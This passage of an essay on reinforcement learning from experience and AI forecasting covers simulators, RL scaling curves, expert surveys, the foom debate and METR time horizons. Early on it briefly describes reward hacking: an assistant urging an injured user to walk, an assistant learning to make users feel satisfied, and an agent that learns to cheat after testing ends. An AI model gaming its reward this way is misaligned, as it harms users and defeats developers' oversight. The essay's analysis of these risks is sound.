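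A program can check such rewards, but they are much easier to cheat than a game of Go. An assistant rewarded for a user's step count might urge someone to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton suggest that feedback from users could correct the reward over time. That would catch harms that users notice quickly, but not an assistant that had learned to make users feel satisfied, or one whose bad advice does harm that takes ten years to become apparent.

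### Ineffable Intelligence: practice without human data

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. He wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for Sequoia, describes the plan: "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent would learn everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs by acting "in a world built to teach it". These are aims, and the fullest description of them comes from Sequoia, which has invested in the project.

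The people who build a simulated world decide what there is to learn in it. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. Inside a simulator, it could at best derive the laws that the programmers had put there, including their mistakes. To discover unknown physics, it would need real experiments, which are slow. Mathematics is the exception, because a program like Lean contains all the rules that a proof has to obey, so an agent could in principle discover new theorems without real experiments.

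Language is another difficulty. Bakhtin and colleagues pointed out that agents learning to talk without human data would almost certainly not speak English. Ineffable's system would therefore have to learn from people at some stage if people were to use its discoveries. It could learn to translate at the end, after it had developed its own way of thinking, but nobody has yet shown this working for anything as broad as science.

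### Sutton's big world

Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is the idea that the world is always far larger and more complex than any agent in it. *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a talk he gave at MIT, applies the idea to data: no dataset people can collect covers the whole world. The same reasoning applies to simulators. If no model of the world is ever complete, an agent will keep meeting things its training left out and will have to keep learning while it works.

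*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which an agent is limited whatever its capacity, because it is part of its own environment. Roughly, a bigger agent also makes the world bigger, since the world contains the agent. Other agents that are learning add more parts of the world that keep changing.

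Silver and Sutton agree that experience should replace human data and that an agent should never stop learning, but they disagree about where that experience should come from. Silver's company intends to supply it in worlds built for the purpose. Sutton hypothesizes that any such world will be too small, and that the most important experience comes from the real world while the agent is in use.

The evidence in robotics favours each of them on different tasks. A simulator only has to contain whatever affects the choice of action, not the whole world, and engineers managed to specify most of what matters in drone racing. The hypothesis is much more persuasive for managing a team, where almost anything about the people involved might matter and the people change. Table tennis lies in between, since Sony's robot trained in simulation but needed real matches to expose the simulator's errors.

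Learning during use has problems that Sutton's argument does not solve. Unlike a simulation, the real world cannot be sped up, and mistakes there do harm. If a task gives a result once a week, one agent gets 52 results a year. A million copies pooling their experience would get 52 million, enough for serious learning if their situations were similar enough for one copy's lessons to help another. The reward also has to remain reliable without a designer watching each attempt. An agent that keeps learning can learn to cheat after its developers finish testing it, which a fixed policy cannot do.

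### Many environments for one language model

Other developers keep the language model and build it many practice environments, such as coding tasks, simulated offices and games with written rules. They reason that a model that already reads, writes and programs needs practice at a wide range of checkable tasks rather than one enormous world. If the range is wide enough, the skills should carry over to tasks that nobody built an environment for. The experiments with CoinRun, Procgen and *GAMESMITH* support the claim that variety helps, but they do not show that practice on office tasks would carry over to a task as different as running the office.

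Practice environments are expensive because they require human labour as well as computation. If an expert took a month to build and test each one, 10,000 environments would take more than 800 years of labour. A large company could pay for that, but a month may be too short for difficult work, given that mathematicians spent months adjusting AlphaEvolve's rewards.

Automation could lower the cost of building environments. Language models can write games and check each other's versions, as in *GAMESMITH*, and models like Genie 3 can generate whole visual worlds. A generated world still needs a reward, though, and two models can produce the same wrong one. Small details of an environment can also have large effects. In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash proved fewer theorems than Claude Opus 4.5 when both used another group's program, but more when both used *h1*, which let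 them work with Lean more efficiently.

Silver objects that the approach starts from human knowledge and will inherit its limits. The strong form of this objection is hard to maintain, because models that began with human text have now proved theorems that no human had proved, but they may still miss ideas very unlike ours. Jerry Tworek, who helped to develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since founded his own company, makes a different objection, which The Decoder also reports. Today's models train first and work afterwards, whereas people do both at once, and he expects models' abilities to remain limited until they can do the same. More environments would only postpone the moment when a model meets something new and cannot learn from it. This matters less if notes and memory can substitute for learning, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they largely can within a single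 task.

The bitter lesson suggests that much of the labour of building environments by hand may also turn out to be unnecessary. Moalla and colleagues found that a simple loop often matched elaborate, hand-designed procedures for proving theorems when both used the same model. The comparison with environments is imperfect, because a procedure specifies how a model should work, while an environment checks whether the work succeeded. A model can often manage without the instructions, but it is harder to see how it could learn without that feedback.

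### Does practice have to start from human text?

The Decoder notes that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect language models to make a lot more progress. The best argument for starting with human text is that it makes the first success much easier to find. Random play in backgammon always produces a winner, but random steps in Lean almost never produce an interesting proof. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and there are 100 possible tactics at each. Random choice would find it about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A network that had learned from human proofs and gave each correct step a probability of 30% would find it about once in 170,000 attempts, which a computer can feasibly make.

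Another way past this obstacle is a curriculum, in which a learner could start with one-step proofs and use what it learned to find two-step proofs. Artificial problems served a similar purpose for AlphaTensor, which needed no human algorithms. So human text is not necessary in principle, at least where someone can generate easy problems that lead towards the hard ones, which is plausible for proofs. It is difficult to say what the one-step version of writing a contract or comforting a patient would be, and what counts as success in these tasks depends on human language and customs from the start.

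AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve and the systems that have settled open Erdős problems all began with models trained on human text. AlphaTensor began without human text and became very good at one game. Ineffable Intelligence is betting that an agent can also gain broad ability from experience alone. If an agent that had never seen human text learned one subject in a simulator and then learned an unrelated one much faster than an untrained agent could, that would be strong evidence for the bet.

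## What do narrow successes tell a forecaster about broad human-level ability?

A forecaster predicting when AI will match people at most kinds of work has to start from narrow successes, because nobody has yet shown that practice in simulators alone produces broad ability. Games have the longest record of programs catching up with people and of experts trying to predict when they would.

### From beginner to champion

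AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long programs took to get from a human beginner's level to that of the best players:

| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional, not the very best) | about 20 |

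The starting dates are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes the 1957 date from an unsourced diagram in a book. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs had passed beginners by 1987.

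The end date for crossing the human range depends on the standard used. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) uses that defeat as the end date and gets about four decades. AI Impacts instead used 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and passed Kasparov's 2851. For checkers, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases the date on six draws between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness.

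Progress on other tasks was much faster. Programs that recognise objects in photographs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Chess programs also kept improving after they reached human level, and the best rating rose by about another 650 points between 2006 and 2020.

The table spans decades mostly because researchers needed that time to find good methods and get faster computers. A single program can cross the same range much faster, as AlphaGo Zero did in a day and a half. Anyone who applies the table to a new skill is assuming that the method hasn't been found yet. If it has, and the skill can be simulated well, building the simulator may take longer than the learning.

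### What experts expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asking them, among other things, when 32 specific milestones would become feasible. Levermore (2023) checked which of these AI had publicly reached by February 2023, about six and a half years later. The table shows nine of the 32 milestones.

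| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance, from 2016 | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 3.0 | no |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 | no |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft II | 6.0 | no |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | yes |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | no |
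| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10.0 | yes |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 | no |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | no |

Levermore estimated that the experts' answers implied about nine successes out of 32 by then, and he counted ten. He also calculated the experts' Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later.

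That is a respectable result, but part of it comes from errors that cancelled out. Levermore found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Such errors can offset each other in an average, but not in a forecast of when AI will be able to do everything, because that depends on the slowest skills.

Some of the misses may have occurred because laboratories weren't interested in the tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but Levermore could check only what laboratories had published. In StarCraft, AlphaStar came close to the very best players in 2019, but that result is hard to interpret. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees with observers who said that an earlier version had beaten two professionals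 through speed and accuracy no human could match.

The Go milestone remains a better example of a hard milestone. The survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played roughly 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo Zero's first run took nearly a hundred times as many. The milestone also shows how unreliable such forecasts are. Grace and colleagues' figure of 17.6 years combines answers to two versions of the question, while Levermore's median of 8.5 years uses the answers to only one.

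The Putnam forecast of about 2050 now looks far too late, because GPT-5.6 Sol has already solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad, a comparable contest. The experts were too optimistic about several games and much too pessimistic about competition mathematics, even though both have clear rules and checkable results.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected broad ability to build up slowly from many special-purpose parts and much accumulated knowledge, spread across many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could replace most of those parts and that knowledge.

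In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and became stronger. One laboratory built the program with a simple method, without buying parts from a large market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. This progress did not require the program to redesign itself.

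Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system suited to self-play and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he argued that its success was still informative. If general ability had to come slowly and field by field, he would have expected progress in a single field to look slower and messier than AlphaGo's.

Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about breadth, and whether one small system could beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computers have long had simple tools that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and together these tools did not amount to general intelligence. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. In his experience, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been slow enough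 that human-level AI might take centuries.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, took a different approach. In a 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he tried to measure the jump in Go. He estimated that DeepMind's best self-taught program was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of roughly 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five. After allowing for better hardware and for self-play's tendency to inflate ratings, he guessed that Go programs were about ten years ahead of the trend.

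Christiano accepted that the jump was large and attributed it to how little anyone had previously spent on Go. A small field can advance suddenly when a well-funded lab enters it, but he expected a technology worth billions to improve more steadily, because many companies are already looking for every gain. He agreed that if AI's work on improving AI went the way AlphaZero did, it would happen extremely fast, but he thought important technologies rarely develop that way. Yudkowsky suspected that people who favor smooth progress can always find some industry that fits the pattern.

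Language models have since given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computation beat more specialised programs. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's emphasis on complexity. But these models got their breadth by learning from human writing, so they hardly support Yudkowsky's remark that "our accumulated skills are crap". Their development has also looked much more like an industry than AlphaGo's did.

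Yudkowsky later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity such systems needed. He also thought it had become more plausible that AI might stay for a while at levels that are interesting but not superintelligent. AlphaGo Zero could not have settled the original question, because its skill at Go did not carry over to anything else.

### Why transfer decides the answer

Suppose human-level ability consists of twenty skills, and AI masters each one at a random date within the next twenty years, with every date equally likely.

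If the dates are independent, the skills arrive in year 10 on average. The first is expected after about one year (20 × 1/21) and the last after about nineteen (20 × 20/21). AI will have mastered about half the skills by year 10, but that isn't a sign that the rest are near. With ten skills left and ten years to go, the last one is still expected in about year 19.

If all twenty skills instead depend on one missing idea, which arrives at a random date in the same period, they all arrive together, in year 10 on average. The full set is then complete nine years earlier, although the average date for each skill is unchanged.

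Transfer could be even stronger. If researchers work on all twenty skills separately and the first one mastered transfers to the rest, all twenty arrive in about year 1. A forecaster who knows only the average date for a single skill could therefore defend year 1, year 10 or year 19 as the date for the full set.

Reality seems to lie between these cases, since AlphaZero used the same method for Go, chess and shogi but had to learn each game separately. In the example, suppose such a method arrives in year 10 and each skill then takes half a year to build an environment and train in it. A single team would finish in year 20 and ten teams working in parallel would finish in year 11, so the date now depends on money and labour as well as ideas.

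The example is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that AI masters skills in random order. AI has tended to start with skills that take few resources to practice and have checkable results, so the remaining ones may be harder. This is a reason to expect the last skills to arrive later than a forecaster would predict from a simple count of successes, unless general models find a way around the problem.

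### What more practice buys

If transfer is weak, progress in each field depends largely on how much practice developers can afford there. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how language models improve with reinforcement learning. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of computation C as

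R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how quickly it approaches the ceiling. This curve closely predicted the final result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from only the early part of the run. Different training methods had different ceilings, so a method that looks better early may end up worse.

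A newer paper questions how useful the ceiling is in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually flattens only at amounts of computation that most developers never reach. Before that, a simpler rule fits about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref),

where C_ref is a reference amount of computation and R₀ is now the pass rate at that amount. Each multiplication of computation adds the same number of points. Both rules fitted the paper's data almost perfectly, and their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

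Made-up numbers show why doubling is a short distance for a forecaster. Suppose a model starts at 20% and reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours and 50% after 30,000. Both rules can pass through the last two points:

| GPU-hours | If there is a ceiling of 60% | If each tripling adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 60,000 | 54% | 56% |
| 270,000 | 59% | 70% |
| 810,000 | 60% | 80% |

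The two predictions differ by no more than ordinary noise at 60,000 GPU-hours, but at 810,000 one has the model failing 40% of problems and the other 20%. The second rule might hold long enough to matter, but it must eventually fail because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

Performance ceilings can also change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments a much larger model matched and then passed one with 8 billion weights using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Training on mathematics and code together still gave a predictable performance curve for each. This is encouraging for training one model on many subjects, but it does not show that practice in mathematics would improve performance in a third subject.

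On either curve, gains slow when developers can no longer keep multiplying their computation. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about the series. A better method or a larger model could offset the slowdown, but neither curve can be used to predict when one will arrive.

### General models at chess and poker

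A forecaster can also ask how well broad training transfers to games that specialised programs mastered long ago. In 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, launched Game Arena, where language models play one another. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition. The models received the game only as text, had no tools, and got no help checking whether a move was legal.

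Game Arena added poker and the party game Werewolf in 2026. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that Werewolf players have to compare other players' claims with their votes, while poker tests how they handle risk. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking at the time. But a ranking among language models does not show how any of them would do against Libratus or Stockfish.

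*ChessArena* (2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 language models. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to a player that chose moves at random. AI Impacts gives ratings of about 800 for a beginner, about 2200 for a professional and over 3500 for the best specialised program of 2020. That program is roughly 2,400 points above Maia-1100, though the ratings come from different pools of players and are not exactly comparable. On the Elo scale, a gap that large means the weaker side would score about one point in a million games.

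These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the best models can do now. They do show that a model in 2025 could be useful across many subjects and still be poor at a game covered extensively in its training data. Training specifically on chess helped the small model Qwen3-8B approach the level of much larger models.

The no-tools rule matters too, because a language model with access to a computer can play superhuman chess by copying Stockfish's moves, just as a person with a laptop can. For most practical purposes, a general model that knows when to call a specialised program does not need the skill itself. This works only where such a program exists or the model can build one, which again favours tasks with a good simulator. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that they have also recently improved very fast at unfamiliar games, so weak chess is not evidence of a general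 inability to play games.

### What current forecasts assume

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

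Measurements have since reached the limit of what the test can measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March had already lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

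The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, estimates a somewhat longer doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, April 2026). The difference matters a lot over several doublings. Going from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. That would happen around the end of 2027 at 89 days per doubling, in mid-2028 at four months, and near the end of 2029 at 196 days. These dates are simple extrapolations, not forecasts by either group.

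METR's tasks come mostly from software, so using its trend to predict when AI will be able to do other kinds of work requires an assumption about transfer. A model that can do programming work that takes a person a year might still be unable to run a shop for a week. Kokotajlo's group relies on a less direct route, in which AI automates AI research and then helps to develop the abilities it lacks. Programming skill would not have to transfer to every job, but skill at checkable tasks would have to transfer to research, where it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good.

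The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. Someone who held both the median expert's view on timing and that 80% estimate would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

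The definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. In the example with twenty skills, it is met only when AI reaches that level in the last one. The question does not specify how much transfer to assume, so two panellists who agree about progress in software could give dates decades apart.

The 2050 forecast and METR's trend measure different things, so neither corrects or refutes the other. Question wording can also change forecasts a great deal. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but expected all occupations to become fully automatable only in 122 years, although the two questions are logically similar. Still, the panel's forecast may well be too slow, since the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest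 its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### What should move a forecast

Another program beating a champion at a game with an exact simulator should hardly change anyone's mind about broad human-level ability, since programs have been doing so since the 1990s. Evidence about whether skill transfers beyond training should count for much more. Robin Hanson, for example, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he could be swayed by single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and that he was interested in tracking how many American jobs had been automated.

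Several results would be good reasons to expect broad human-level ability sooner:

- Time horizons in work far from software, such as planning a laboratory study or handling a legal dispute, double about as fast as they do in software.
- A model that has practised in thousands of environments needs much less practice at an unrelated task than a model of the same size that has practised in ten.
- A general model reaches master strength at chess without tools and without special training in the game.
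- Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also improves work that no program can check, as judged by experts who do not know which model produced it.

Others would point to a later date:

- Models keep improving only in fields for which developers have built environments, and each new field costs about as much as the one before.
- Reinforcement-learning curves flatten well below expert level, and neither larger models nor new methods raise the ceiling.
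- On a new set of tasks lasting weeks or months, METR finds that horizons double much more slowly than they did below 16 hours.
- Benchmark scores approach 100% while the share of jobs that companies can automate barely changes, even where the law and customers would allow it.
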